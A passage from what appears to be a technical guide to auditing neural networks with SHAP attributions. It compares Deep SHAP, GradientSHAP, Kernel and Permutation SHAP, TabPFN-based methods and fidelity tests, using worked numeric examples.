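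The 2017 version of Deep SHAP compared the record with a single reference, the average of the background rows. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, showed that this is wrong for nonlinear models and that the attributions must be computed against each background row and then averaged. In the two-column network, suppose the background rows are (0, 2) and (4, 0), where the network outputs 0 and 4, so the base value is 2. The average of the rows is (2, 1), which is also the record we want to explain, so the single-reference method gives both columns zero, even though the prediction is 1, one unit below the base value. Comparing the record with each row separately and averaging the results gives the exact Shapley values, −0.75 and −0.25.

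### Why Deep SHAP gets the split wrong

Even with one background row, Deep SHAP gives the wrong attributions for our network. With (0, 0) as the background row, the unit's input and the ReLU's output both rise from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1. The attribution of x₁ is 1 × 1 × 2 = 2, and that of x₂ is 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1. The exact values are 1.5 and −0.5, so Deep SHAP overstates the attribution of x₁ by a third and doubles that of x₂.

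The mistake comes from handling the ReLU and the weighted sum in separate steps. The ReLU has one input, so its share of the change is exact. Deep SHAP then passes that share back through the weighted sum as if the ReLU were a straight line with the same slope for every coalition. But when x₂ is present and x₁ is absent, the ReLU is off and x₂ has no effect. Deep SHAP never evaluates that coalition. It gives the same answer we got from the single order x₁, x₂, in which the ReLU stays on throughout.

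This way of computing multipliers is called the Rescale rule. DeepLIFT also has a more careful rule, RevealCancel, which separates the inputs that push a unit up from those that push it down and computes exact Shapley values for these two groups. In our network each group has one column, so RevealCancel gives the exact values, 1.5 and −0.5. When a group holds several columns, RevealCancel still divides the group's total linearly among them. Chen and colleagues (2019) tested both rules and a modified RevealCancel on a ReLU applied to the sum of four inputs plus 100, at 100 random points. The modified version came much closer to the exact values than Rescale and somewhat closer than the original RevealCancel. Splitting the inputs into more groups would improve the accuracy further, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

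An additivity check can't detect any of this. Chen and colleagues (2021) prove that if the attributions within each layer sum correctly, so do the attributions for the whole network, however each layer divides the credit. Rerunning Deep SHAP doesn't help either, because it returns the same numbers every time when the background dataset is fixed.

### How large the error is

Wang and colleagues compared several methods with reference values on two small classification datasets, one with eight columns describing yeast proteins and the other with thirty columns of breast tumour measurements. They divided the average absolute error per column by the sum of the exact attributions, so an error of 0.1 means that a column's attribution is off by a tenth of the total being explained, on average. The networks were ShapNets, an architecture described below.

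| Network and data | Columns | Deep SHAP | Kernel SHAP, 77 coalitions | Kernel SHAP, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ShapNet, yeast | 8 | 0.307 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Shallow ShapNet, yeast | 8 | 0.516 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Deep ShapNet, tumours | 30 | 0.120 | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| Shallow ShapNet, tumours | 30 | 0.058 | 0.022 | 0.002 |

Deep SHAP had a larger error than Kernel SHAP in every row of the table, even when Kernel SHAP used only 77 coalitions. This ordering is more trustworthy than the sizes of the errors, because the sum in the measure's denominator can be close to zero, which inflates the result. This probably explains why Kernel SHAP at its default setting had an error above 200,000 on one group of untrained networks. On the yeast data, the standard deviation of Deep SHAP's error was larger than its average. For the tumour data, the "exact" values came from a long run of Kernel SHAP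 with 65,536 coalitions, which may make Kernel SHAP look slightly more accurate than it is. ShapNets also differ from the MLPs auditors usually see, so the table doesn't show what error to expect on an ordinary network.

A test on an ordinary dense network was more favourable. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (Bödeker, Kusters and Müller, 2025) studied networks that correct errors in quantum computers. For one with twelve inputs, the researchers calculated SHAP values for 14,000 records, both with Deep SHAP and by going through every coalition, and compared how the values of different inputs correlated with each other. The patterns looked similar, although Deep SHAP seemed to give more credit to the inputs that signal one particularly harmful type of fault, and the researchers concluded that their interpretation would not change. This supports using Deep SHAP for broad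 patterns over many records. It is weak evidence about any single attribution, because two methods can produce similar correlations from quite different individual values.

Noise can also do more damage than bias. In 2019, Chen and colleagues explained a neural network that fed into a tree model, using simulated data with 60 columns. They ranked the columns by attribution and measured how quickly the model recovered its accuracy as they revealed the columns in that order. Deep SHAP did slightly better than Kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples and another sampling method with 4,000. They suspected that noise had hurt the sampling methods. But the test favored Deep SHAP, because the simulated outcome was a weighted sum of the columns and Deep SHAP is exact for linear models.

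The 2021 paper suggests using Deep SHAP to debug models and find patterns worth investigating, especially when the model is very large. For high-stakes decisions, it suggests running a method with proper guarantees to completion or using an interpretable model. In an audit, Deep SHAP can therefore screen thousands of records, but a finding about one person should be based on Kernel SHAP or Permutation SHAP.

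### GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP, also called expected gradients, is based on the network's ordinary derivatives. It draws a background row b and a random number α between 0 and 1, and it goes to the point that lies a fraction α of the way from b to the record x. There it computes the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with each column, and multiplies it by the difference between the record and the background row. The attribution is the average over many draws:

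$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{b,\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)\right]$$

Each draw takes one forward and one backward pass, however many columns there are. The network has to be differentiable, and the auditor needs access to its gradients, so the method doesn't work on a model that returns only predictions through a web service.

There are two sources of error. The random draws add noise, which shrinks as their number grows, and the average converges to the Aumann–Shapley value instead of the Shapley value. The Shapley value switches each column from absent to present in one step, in every possible order, while the Aumann–Shapley value gradually raises all the columns together along a straight line. In our network, x₁ is larger than x₂ all along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), so the ReLU stays on and the gradient is always (1, −1). The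 attributions are 2 and −1, as with Deep SHAP, and they sum to 1.

That agreement follows from how the two methods are defined, so it does not confirm the values. For a single unit, the average slope along the straight line is the total change in the activation divided by the total change in its input, which is Deep SHAP's multiplier. In any network with one hidden layer and a linear output, GradientSHAP with enough draws therefore gives the same answer as the Rescale rule, whether or not that answer is right. In deeper networks the two can differ, but neither method tests a column on its own. For a useful check, an auditor needs a method that evaluates coalitions.

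Gradient-based methods also handle categorical features poorly. Chen and colleagues' survey lists discrete features as something that Shapley-based methods can handle and gradient-based methods cannot. If road type is one-hot encoded, the halfway point between an interstate and a residential street is a road that is half of each, which does not occur in the training data. If the network looks up an embedding for each category, the category code has no gradient. The usual workaround is to compute attributions for the embedding's components and add them up. This gives one number per column, but the path still passes through embeddings that belong to no category.

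### Paying for the explanation in advance

Some methods do much of the computation in advance. FastSHAP trains a second network to predict the SHAP values of the first, using the same weighted regression as Kernel SHAP. Each explanation then takes a single forward pass. The second network makes its own errors, and Chen and colleagues note in their survey that these change from one training run to the next.

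Wang and colleagues' ShapNets build the explanation into the model. They consist of small modules with two to four inputs each, so each module can compute its own exact Shapley values. Networks with a single layer of these modules give exact values for the whole network. Networks with several layers give approximations, with an average error of 0.050 on the yeast data, against 0.307 for Deep SHAP on the same networks. A deep ShapNet was slightly less accurate than two comparable ordinary networks, classifying 95.9 percent of the tumours correctly against their 96.6 and 97.1 percent. A developer who is still designing the model can choose a ShapNet, but this doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished MLP.

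### Attention, normalisation and masks

Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP work on any architecture because they use only the model's outputs. Deep SHAP requires a rule for every type of layer. Lundberg and Lee's version covers linear layers, max pooling and activation functions with one input, which is enough for a plain MLP. It can also handle batch normalisation, which at prediction time only shifts and scales each unit by fixed amounts.

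The FT-Transformer and TabNet contain layers that these rules don't cover. Attention multiplies two sets of numbers that are both computed from the record, so changing a column changes both. Layer normalisation divides each unit by the spread of the units in the same row. TabNet multiplies the record by masks that are computed from the record itself.

Many auditors use the shap and Captum libraries for this work and can easily miss how they handle such layers. In versions up to 2025, shap's PyTorch code for Deep SHAP attached its rules to the layer types it recognised. For any other layer, it printed a warning and used the ordinary gradient. Captum's DeepLIFT also replaced the gradient only for a fixed list of activation functions, and it required each activation to be a separate module that the network used once. Neither library could attach a rule to an operation written as a plain function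 call, and developers often write the softmax and matrix products in attention that way. Bödeker and colleagues say that Deep SHAP can be applied to every type of network that TensorFlow can train. It may well run on all of them, but a run without errors does not show that every layer has a correct rule.

An additivity check does help here. Suppose a network multiplies two columns and we explain the output at (1, 1) against (0, 0). The ordinary gradient is 1 for each column, so the attributions sum to 2, although the output rose by only 1. In the same versions of shap, Deep SHAP stopped with an error if the sum was off by more than 0.01, but users could turn this check off with a single argument. An auditor who gets the error on an FT-Transformer should switch to Kernel SHAP or Permutation SHAP rather than turn the check off.

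The check can miss an error at the softmax at the end of a classifier. Each class's probability depends on the scores of all the classes. A rule that divides the change in a class's probability by the change in that class's own score gives the right total, but it assigns zero to a column that affects the probability only through the other classes' scores. Explaining the scores instead of the probabilities avoids this. With two classes, the auditor can explain the difference between the two scores, which is the log-odds.

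An auditor can measure Deep SHAP's error on the network under audit, even with forty columns. The auditor picks a record and a background row, then copies the record's values into thirty of the background row's columns. Those thirty columns are now identical in both rows, so their exact Shapley values are zero. Computing the exact values for the other ten takes 1,024 network runs. The auditor then runs Deep SHAP on the same two rows and compares its values with the exact ones. Repeating this with other records and other sets of ten columns shows how much the error varies. The altered background row is closer to the record than a full background row would be, so the errors may be smaller than in normal use. A large error is therefore a good reason to stop relying on Deep SHAP for that network.

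## Computing SHAP values for pretrained tabular models

Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP work on TabPFN as they do on any other network. But TabPFN also makes it practical to refit the model for every coalition, with the absent columns removed from the training data, which would take far too long with an MLP. Shapley values computed by refitting have a different meaning from those computed on a single fitted model.

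### How TabPFN uses the training table

TabPFN uses the same weights for every table, whereas an MLP stores what it has learned from a table in its weights. TabPFN therefore needs the user's labelled rows, called the context, each time it predicts. In the first version, the labelled rows exchange information with one another through attention, and each row to predict draws only on the labelled rows (Rundel, Kobialka et al., 2024, *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*). "Fitting" TabPFN therefore means little more than storing the context.

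Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a later version that first compresses each row into a single vector. To classify a new row, the network compares that row's vector with those of the labelled rows and averages their labels, giving the most similar rows the most weight. A predicted risk of 0.3 means roughly that crashes with severe injuries received 30 percent of the weight.

The predictor under audit is therefore the weights plus one particular context, and the auditor needs both. The background dataset is separate and only provides values for absent columns, although it often comes from the same training table as the context.

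### Filling in a column or removing it

Let f(x; D) be the prediction for row x with context D. Marginal filling changes only the row x, so the context D is the same for every coalition. Column removal deletes the absent columns from both the row and the context, which leaves a narrower table D_S with the same labels:

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, D_S)$$

Filling in the absent columns uses the same predictor for every coalition, whereas removing them gives each coalition its own. An exact explanation of ten columns by removal therefore requires 1,023 predictors (the empty coalition gets the average prediction), and people actually make predictions with only the one that has all ten columns.

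Filling and refitting give different attributions in the earlier example of two columns with a correlation of 0.8. Suppose the outcome is x₁ plus noise, and TabPFN learns f = x₁ from the full table. At the point (1, 1), filling gives x₁ an attribution of 1 and x₂ an attribution of 0. If we remove x₁ and refit, the best prediction of the outcome is 0.8·x₂, so x₂ alone has a value of 0.8. Refitting therefore gives attributions of 0.6 and 0.4, the same as the conditional ones.

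For an accurate model, refitting on each subset of columns gives approximately the conditional values, as Frye and colleagues found with 1,024 random forests. But each refit makes its own errors, which enter the attributions even though the deployed model never made them.

Removal has the advantage of never evaluating the model on an impossible row, such as a residential street with a 70 mph limit. It also shows, with just one refit, how a prediction would change if the developer deleted a column from the table before fitting. This helps in deciding whether to keep a column for race or sex. But an auditor who wants to know how the deployed predictor uses a column should use filling.

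### Refitting for every coalition

Rundel and colleagues introduced column removal for TabPFN as an improvement to Kernel SHAP and called it exact retraining. For each sampled coalition, they drop the absent columns and run the model once. They compared the cost of this with filling by counting connections between rows, since attention takes most of the computing time. With n context rows, k records to explain, M coalitions and L background rows, the counts grow as

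$$\text{filling: } n^2 + n\,k\,M\,L \qquad\qquad \text{removal: } (n^2 + n\,k)\,M$$

Removal repeats the n² term for every coalition but needs no background rows. With 256 context rows, 64 coalitions and 10 background rows, explaining 128 records takes about 21 million connections with filling and 6.3 million with removal. Explaining one record takes 0.23 million with filling and 4.2 million with removal, so the method that needs fewer connections depends on how many records the auditor wants to explain.

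They tested both methods on three six-column classification datasets, using 256 context rows and 128 records and repeating every run 25 times. For the same number of connections, removal almost always had a smaller error than filling, and its error settled at a lower level. On one dataset, filling did better when the number of connections was small.

The test is weaker evidence about accuracy than it seems. The paper defines Shapley values by retraining and treats filling as an approximation, so the "exact" values in the test presumably came from refitting. If so, part of filling's remaining error is the difference between two definitions of the Shapley value, which more computation would not remove. This result gives an auditor who wants marginal values no reason to prefer removal.

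### What caching changed

The running-time comparison is also out of date. TabPFN-3 can store its processed context in a cache, after which each new row takes between 0.1 and 3 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU when sent in batches of 100. Filling leaves the context unchanged, so every filled row can use the same cache, whereas removal changes the context for each coalition and requires a new fit. With a million labelled rows, one fit takes about 107 seconds, so 1,024 refits would take about 30 hours, although the auditor could reuse them for every record.

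With 200,000 labelled rows and 500 columns, Prior Labs took 1.08 seconds per record to compute SHAP values by filling in the columns left out of each coalition. This was more than 120 times faster than without the cache. The calculation used 1,024 coalitions, about a third of Kernel SHAP's default for 500 columns, and the timing does not measure how accurate the values were.

In its current documentation, Prior Labs recommends filling and warns that removal is substantially slower. The shapiq library, which computes Shapley values and interactions, defaults to removal instead. According to shapiq's *Explaining TabPFN*, its general explainer switches to column removal automatically when the user passes it a TabPFN model. Two auditors using standard tools could therefore explain the same prediction and get SHAP values of 1 and 0 with one tool, but 0.6 and 0.4 with the other. The audit report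 has to state which method the software used. This also applies to audits of TabICL, another pretrained model, which comes with its own fast approximation of SHAP values.

The choice of SHAP method also depends on how a company runs TabPFN. The cached route works only on a local copy, so users of the cloud service need a separate function that packs many filled rows into each request. Some companies may instead deploy a small tree ensemble distilled from TabPFN-3 (trained to imitate its predictions). The audit should then explain the ensemble, and TreeSHAP can compute its SHAP values exactly.

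### Conditional values for any model

TabPFN can also help audit other models by serving as the second model that conditional SHAP values require, as in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*. The method labels each row with the audited model's prediction instead of the real outcome, keeps only the coalition's columns, and gives the result to TabPFN as context. TabPFN's output for the record being explained then estimates the value of that coalition. Because the labels come from the audited model, the estimates also reflect that model's mistakes.

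The study compared four ways of setting up the context:

- One context per coalition, containing only that coalition's columns.
- One full context for all coalitions, with the absent columns of the record marked as missing. TabPFN accepts missing values, so this takes no preparation.
- One augmented context of about 50,000 rows, divided into blocks. Each block has the columns absent from one coalition blanked out, so the context contains examples of every pattern. With eight columns each coalition gets about 196 rows, and with fourteen only three.
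- One augmented context per coalition size, which leaves more rows for each pattern.

In a simulation with eight correlated columns, where the true values were known, using a separate context for each coalition gave the best results of any regression-based method. Methods that assume normally distributed data did even better, but the simulated data were normal, and these methods were notably less accurate on data with a different distribution. Using one TabPFN pass instead of the default average of eight cut the prediction time from 134 to 18 seconds with little loss of accuracy.

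The true values are unknown on real data, so the study measured the squared difference between the model's full prediction and the estimated value of each coalition, averaged over coalitions and records. Lower is better, but even perfect estimates would score above zero. The table gives results for the default TabPFN-2.5 with eight passes.

| Data and audited model | Columns | Filling, columns treated as independent | Best method without TabPFN | TabPFN, one context per coalition | TabPFN, absent columns marked missing |
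|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, numeric columns, projection pursuit | 7 | 8.679 | 1.169 | 1.137 | 6.501 |
| Abalone, all columns, projection pursuit | 8 | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.144 | 7.277 |
| Diabetes, partial least squares | 10 | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 | 0.449 |
| Wine, random forest | 11 | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.145 | 0.245 |
| Census income, boosted trees | 14 | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.088 |

TabPFN was slightly ahead on the three smooth models and behind on the two tree models, whose predictions jump at particular values. The researchers call the gap on tree models slight, which is fair for the income data but not for the wine data, where TabPFN's score was twice that of the best method and no better than treating the columns as independent. Neural networks usually have smooth outputs, so the first three rows are the better guide for them.

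Marking columns as missing worked badly everywhere. The researchers suspect this is because TabPFN's synthetic training tables rarely had whole columns missing. An auditor should not use blank cells as a shortcut for absent columns, even though the software accepts them and returns a prediction. The augmented contexts worked much better but were slower. The version with one context per coalition size came close to separate contexts on the abalone data.

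### A model that outputs its own attributions

*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) introduces ShapPFN, a small TabPFN-style transformer with the attributions built into the network. It outputs a base value and one contribution per column and class. Its score for a class is the base value plus that class's contributions, so additivity holds by construction.

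ShapPFN's pretraining includes an additional loss because contributions that sum to the prediction are not necessarily Shapley values. For each synthetic table, the training procedure samples some coalitions of columns, fills in the absent columns from random rows and averages the model's outputs for each coalition. It then penalises the squared difference between this average and the sum of the base value and the present columns' contributions, using Kernel SHAP's weights. ShapPFN therefore learns marginal Shapley values, which suit a model audit.

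On the six tuning datasets used for this comparison, ShapPFN's contributions matched Kernel SHAP's with an average R² of 0.963, where 1 is a perfect match. ShapPFN took about 0.04 seconds to explain 50 records, and Kernel SHAP took 46 seconds. Without the additional loss, the same architecture had an average R² of 0.163. On one dataset its R² was −0.826, which is worse than giving every column the same constant value. Over all fourteen datasets tested, including eight not used for tuning, the average R² was 0.963 with the loss and 0.179 without it.

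These datasets had about ten columns or fewer because Kernel SHAP was too slow on wider ones. Pretraining used tables with only two to five columns, so there is no evidence about a crash table with forty columns.

ShapPFN explains only its own predictions, so an auditor can't use it on an existing TabPFN model. Replacing TabPFN with ShapPFN reduces accuracy somewhat. Across 45 classification datasets, ShapPFN had an average AUC of 0.848, against 0.872 for TabPFN's second version and 0.851 for a random forest. An equally small model without attributions also scored 0.848, so the gap seems to come mostly from ShapPFN's size and training. On a dataset of diseased trees in satellite images, ShapPFN scored 0.852 and TabPFN 0.987. Current TabPFN versions are stronger than the one tested, so the loss from switching today is probably larger.

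### Attributions without access to the model

A regulator or a rejected applicant may have a table of inputs and predictions but no way to run the model. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) pretrained ExplainerPFN, a TabPFN-style network, for this situation. They generated synthetic tables, trained a small neural network on each and computed its SHAP values. ExplainerPFN learned to predict those values from the inputs and predictions alone. A final step adjusts its output so that each record's attributions sum to the prediction minus the base value.

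On eleven public datasets, with a random forest as the hidden model, the correlation between ExplainerPFN's attributions and the forest's true SHAP values ranged from 0.098 to 0.897, with a median of 0.443. A TabPFN model that had learned from ten true explanations did better on seven of the eleven datasets. In a case study on public health insurance in Alabama, with only four columns, the correlation was 0.32. ExplainerPFN got the direction of the effects mostly right but exaggerated the importance of age. Its accuracy also fell as the number of columns grew.

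Better training would not enable ExplainerPFN to audit one particular model. Networks A and B in the earlier road example gave identical predictions for every real crash, but B had a marginal value of +0.16 for "residential" and A had 0. ExplainerPFN would receive the same table for both networks and return the same attributions, so it could not detect the fault in B. Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge this limit, describing the output as an average over the models that could plausibly have produced the predictions, and as "true to the data" instead of true to the model. At most, an auditor can use the attributions to decide what to ask the model's owner. If the owner allows even a modest number of queries, Permutation SHAP on a few records gives stronger evidence.

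An auditor who has only the table can also compute conditional values with TabPFN. This method needs only the audited model's predictions on real rows, because it never evaluates the model on a filled row. The auditor can't use conditional values to tell A from B either, but they are a defined property of the table, so the estimates can be scored against the predictions in it. The method requires one context per coalition, or more than 16,000 for fourteen columns.

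## Whether the values match the model

A SHAP value can fail to match the network in two ways. It can differ from the exact Shapley value, which is estimation error, and a longer or better calculation fixes that. Or it can be exact but have low fidelity, meaning that it misleads the auditor about what the network does with a column. Many benchmarks combine the two in one "faithfulness" score, so an auditor who sees a poor score can't tell whether they need more coalitions or a different kind of explanation.

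### Comparing estimates with exact values

On a table with a dozen columns or so, an auditor can measure estimation error directly:

1. Draw a random sample of records and add the ones on which the audit's findings rest.
2. For each record, run the network on every coalition with every background row, and compute the exact Shapley values.
3. Run the estimator on the same records.
4. Note the largest gap for each column, in the units of the prediction, and count how often a sign or the order of the top few columns changes.

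With twelve columns and 100 background rows, one record takes 409,600 network runs. An MLP that processes a million rows per second finishes 200 records in about 80 seconds, so there is little reason to skip this check on a narrow table.

The exact and estimated values have to be computed with the same background rows and the same output scale, or the comparison will pick up differences in definition. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) reports experiments that found little or no correlation between exact Shapley values and the output of the SHAP software. However, the exact values in that paper average over every possible row with equal weight, while the software averages over the background rows the user supplies. Unless the two sets of rows match, some of the disagreement comes from this difference rather than from estimation error.

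For wider tables, *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes provable bounds on a neural network's exact marginal Shapley values. An estimate outside the bounds is wrong, and one inside them is off by at most the width of the interval. A long run of Permutation SHAP with standard errors is a less rigorous substitute. The reference should come from a different estimator than the one under test, so that the two don't share errors.

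An auditor can also run the whole explanation pipeline on a network whose exact SHAP values are known. If a network adds up a separate function of each column, a column's exact value is its function at the record's value minus that function's average over the background. This catches mistakes such as a wrong output scale or columns in the wrong order. It hardly tests the sampling, because Permutation SHAP needs only one order when there are no interactions. The single-layer ShapNets of Wang and colleagues are a harder test, because their columns interact and their built-in values are still exact. For that test, the explainer must use the ShapNet's fixed reference row as its only background row.

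### Replacing values and watching the prediction

Most fidelity tests change some of the record's values and compare the change in the prediction with the attributions. In a deletion test, the auditor ranks the columns by attribution, replaces their values one after another from the top, and runs the network after each replacement. If the ranking is good, the output for the predicted class falls quickly. An insertion test starts with a neutral row and puts in the record's values step by step. In a correlation test, the auditor replaces random groups of columns and checks whether the groups with the largest total attribution also cause the largest drops in the output.

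All of these tests need a substitute for the removed value. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists noise, a fixed baseline and interpolation as the usual choices. Blurring is a natural way to remove a patch of an image. *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) points out that tables have no equivalent, because a model fills a gap with some other value or treats it as an improbable one, such as infinity.

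The test therefore involves the same choice the auditor made when picking a value function. In the road example, network B predicts a risk of 0.05 for a residential street at 25 mph but 0.90 for one at 70 mph. Its marginal SHAP values were +0.16 for the road type and −0.26 for the speed limit. If the test draws substitutes from the whole background, replacing the speed limit raises the average prediction from 0.05 to 0.475, while replacing the road type changes nothing. The marginal values rank the speed limit first, so they pass. If the test draws only substitutes that fit the remaining column, a residential street always keeps its 25 mph limit. Neither replacement then changes the prediction, so the test cannot distinguish between rankings. A high score on the background version shows that the explainer and the test treat absent features the same way, but it is no evidence that this treatment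 is appropriate.

Exact Shapley values don't always score best, even when the test uses the same value function. In the two-column crash example, the predicted risk was 0.35, and the exact values were 0.15 for the speed limit and 0.10 for darkness. Removing the speed limit lowers the risk by 0.20, removing darkness lowers it by 0.15, and removing both lowers it by 0.25. The score is the correlation between these three drops and the summed attributions of the removed columns, and the exact values score 0.98. Attributions of 0.10 and 0.05 score exactly 1, although they leave out the interaction and add up to only 0.15. If we count "remove nothing" as a fourth case, the exact values score higher, at 0.964 against 0.956.

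### Ten scores on two small networks

*DeepFaith* shows the problems with using such scores to choose the best method. Guo and colleagues wrote ten removal-based metrics in a common notation and applied them to explanations of image, text and tabular models. Two of the twelve tasks used MLPs on tables. One predicts a person's age group from eight health-survey columns (2,278 people), and the other predicts a wholesale customer's sales channel from seven columns (440 customers). The table gives each method's rank among nine, averaged over the ten metrics, where 1 is best.

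| Method | Health survey | Wholesale customers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Plain gradient | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Occlusion | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Feature ablation | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Kernel SHAP | 3.9 | 8.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| GradientSHAP | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| LIME | 4.7 | 2.7 |

Kernel SHAP beats GradientSHAP on the health data but comes last on the wholesale data, so an auditor who chose an explainer by these results would pick a different one for each dataset.

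Estimation error may explain much of Kernel SHAP's poor result. Guo and colleagues used only ten samples for it, although a table with seven columns has 126 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, and the shap package's default would have covered them all. They used five samples for GradientSHAP. Because both estimates were badly undersampled, the results don't show how exact Shapley values would rank against the other methods.

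The health-survey ranks also rest on little evidence. On four of the ten metrics, all eight methods other than DeepFaith have the same score to three decimals. One of these metrics tracks the output for the predicted class as the test removes columns, and its average stayed at 0.875. On another, replacing columns raised the output slightly on average. The substitutes barely changed this network's output, so the test could hardly separate good rankings from bad ones. Kernel SHAP's middling rank depends heavily on one metric, on which it scored 0.531 and the next-best of the eight scored 0.132.

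DeepFaith's lead is unsurprising. It is a network that learns to produce explanations, and its training directly maximises the correlation between summed attributions and drops in the prediction, which several of the metrics measure. Its training examples also had to pass a filter based on all ten metrics. Guo and colleagues aim for an optimal explanation, which maximises the correlation for every record and every collection of removals, and they assume that one exists. None exists in the crash example, because the attributions with a perfect correlation over three removals no longer have the highest correlation when we add the fourth.

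Larger comparisons have not settled which method is most faithful either. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions. A better faithfulness score also may not make an explanation more useful to a reviewer.

### Retraining without the column

A prediction can change after a removal because the altered row is unlike any row in the training data. Retraining avoids this problem. The auditor ranks the columns by mean absolute SHAP value, deletes the top ones from both the training and the test data, trains new networks from several random starting points, and measures the loss of accuracy. The auditor then does the same with randomly chosen columns. If the ranking is good, deleting the top-ranked columns should reduce accuracy more than deleting random ones.

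The test evaluates new networks rather than the one under audit. The earlier network uses only x₁ and ignores x₂, which has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. If the outcome equals x₁, a new network trained without x₁ can still explain 64 percent of the variation in the outcome by using x₂. If x₂ were an exact copy of x₁, deleting x₁ would not reduce the new network's accuracy, and the original network's only input would appear unimportant.

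The test therefore favours conditional values, which passed a version of it in Frye and colleagues' experiment with random forests. Marginal values could fail the test even when they describe the network correctly.

### Testing on a model that anyone can read

With a decision tree, nobody has to guess which columns produced a prediction, because the path from the top of the tree to the leaf lists them. Velmurugan and colleagues used this to test LIME and SHAP on six public datasets:

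1. Train a decision tree and note the columns on each record's path.
2. Explain the record ten times and average the attributions.
3. Take a generous number of top columns, usually as many as the tree's longest path has steps, and compute recall, the share of the path's columns among them.
4. Take only the columns in the top quarter of the distribution of attributions, and compute precision, the share of them that lie on the path.

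| Dataset | Columns | LIME recall | SHAP recall | LIME precision | SHAP precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.894 | 0.972 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.855 | 0.852 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Adult income | 104 | 0.756 | 0.992 | 0.958 | 0.850 |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 0.885 | 0.882 | 0.817 | 0.932 |
| Bike sharing | 12 | 0.803 | 0.822 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Student results | 58 | 0.802 | 0.990 | 0.940 | 0.995 |

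SHAP's clearest advantage is in recall on the two widest tables. Some of the other recall figures are less impressive because a random ranking would also score well. When the longest path had more steps than the table had columns, as with bike sharing, the rule was to take two thirds of the columns. A random ranking would have a recall of about 0.67 there, against SHAP's 0.82. On the income data, a random ranking would get about 0.16.

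SHAP's misses come from a mismatch between the tree's path and the Shapley value. They are not estimation errors, because the study used TreeSHAP, which has no sampling noise. Suppose a tree predicts a risk of 0.05 in daylight whatever the speed limit, and in the dark predicts 0.10 on slow roads and 0.30 on fast ones. For a daytime crash on a fast road, the path contains only lighting. But if half the background crashes happened in the dark, half happened on fast roads, and the two are independent, the speed limit gets a SHAP value of +0.025. This is because SHAP fills in lighting from the background crashes, and the rows that become dark reach the speed test. The +0.025 is calculated correctly, though the auditor may or may not want it.

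Velmurugan and colleagues then tried to extend the test to models without a readable path. They trained boosted trees on the same datasets and moved the important columns to values just inside or just outside the range that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is good, the prediction should change little inside the range and a lot outside it. On all three regression datasets, both LIME and SHAP got a perfect score inside the range and zero outside, as they had with single trees. The researchers suspect that the changes to the columns were too small to send a record to a different leaf. They could not name a better method overall. Since every model was tree-based, the results are not direct evidence about neural networks.

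An auditor can test an explainer by training a network on made-up data with a known rule. But the network may learn a different rule that fits the data equally well, and then a correct explanation of the network will look wrong. Setting the weights by hand avoids this problem, but it tests the explainer on a far simpler network than the one in use.

### Randomising the weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change when random numbers replace the network's trained weights. To check this, the auditor computes the SHAP values, randomizes the weights of the last layer, and computes the values again, then repeats this for each earlier layer in turn until no trained weights remain. If the ranking of columns stays about the same throughout, it may reflect the input data more than the network.

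Similar SHAP rankings before and after a model's weights are randomized are not always a fault. In a linear network, a column's SHAP value is its weight times its deviation from the average. Suppose two columns each have a weight of 1, and a record deviates by 8 in one and 0.5 in the other. The values are then 8 and 0.5. With random weights of 0.2 and −0.9, they become 1.6 and −0.45. Both sets of values are exact, and the columns rank in the same order by absolute value. It is therefore better to compare signed values across many records than absolute rankings for one unusual record.

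Passing the check proves little, because a wrong attribution can also depend on the weights. Deep SHAP's attributions for the small network max(0, x₁ − x₂) were wrong, but they would still change if the weights changed. The check is worth running on Deep SHAP and GradientSHAP, where an unhandled layer can stop the attributions from depending on the weights. For Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP, which use only the network's outputs, it mostly confirms that the software is explaining the right model.

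None of these tests assumes a dishonest developer, but according to Sarpong and Commey, it is well documented that someone can deliberately distort post-hoc explanations while barely changing the predictions.

### A column the network uses can get zero

Even an exact value, free of any distortion, can hide a column's role. Consider a network with two columns and these outputs:

| Columns present | Output |
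|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| column 1 | −1 |
| column 2 | 0 |
| both | 1 |

The function −x₁ + 2x₁x₂ outputs 1 for the record (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 0), the only background row. Column 1 lowers the output by 1 when it comes first and raises it by 1 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0. Column 2 adds 0 when it comes first and 2 when it comes second, so its value is 1. The two values sum to the prediction, as they should.

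An auditor would be wrong to read the zero as "not used", because column 1 changes the output in every order, and replacing its value in the actual record would lower the prediction from 1 to 0. A non-zero marginal value proves that the network uses a column, but a zero doesn't prove that the network ignores it.

This matters most when an auditor concludes that the model does not use a column, such as sex. Permutation SHAP already computes the change in output at every step, so the auditor can check this conclusion with little extra compute by averaging the absolute changes as well as the signed ones. In this example, column 1 has a signed average of 0 and an absolute average of 1. When the signed average is near zero and the absolute average is large, the column's effects cancel, and the auditor can then look at which other columns reverse them.

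### Two networks with the same attribution

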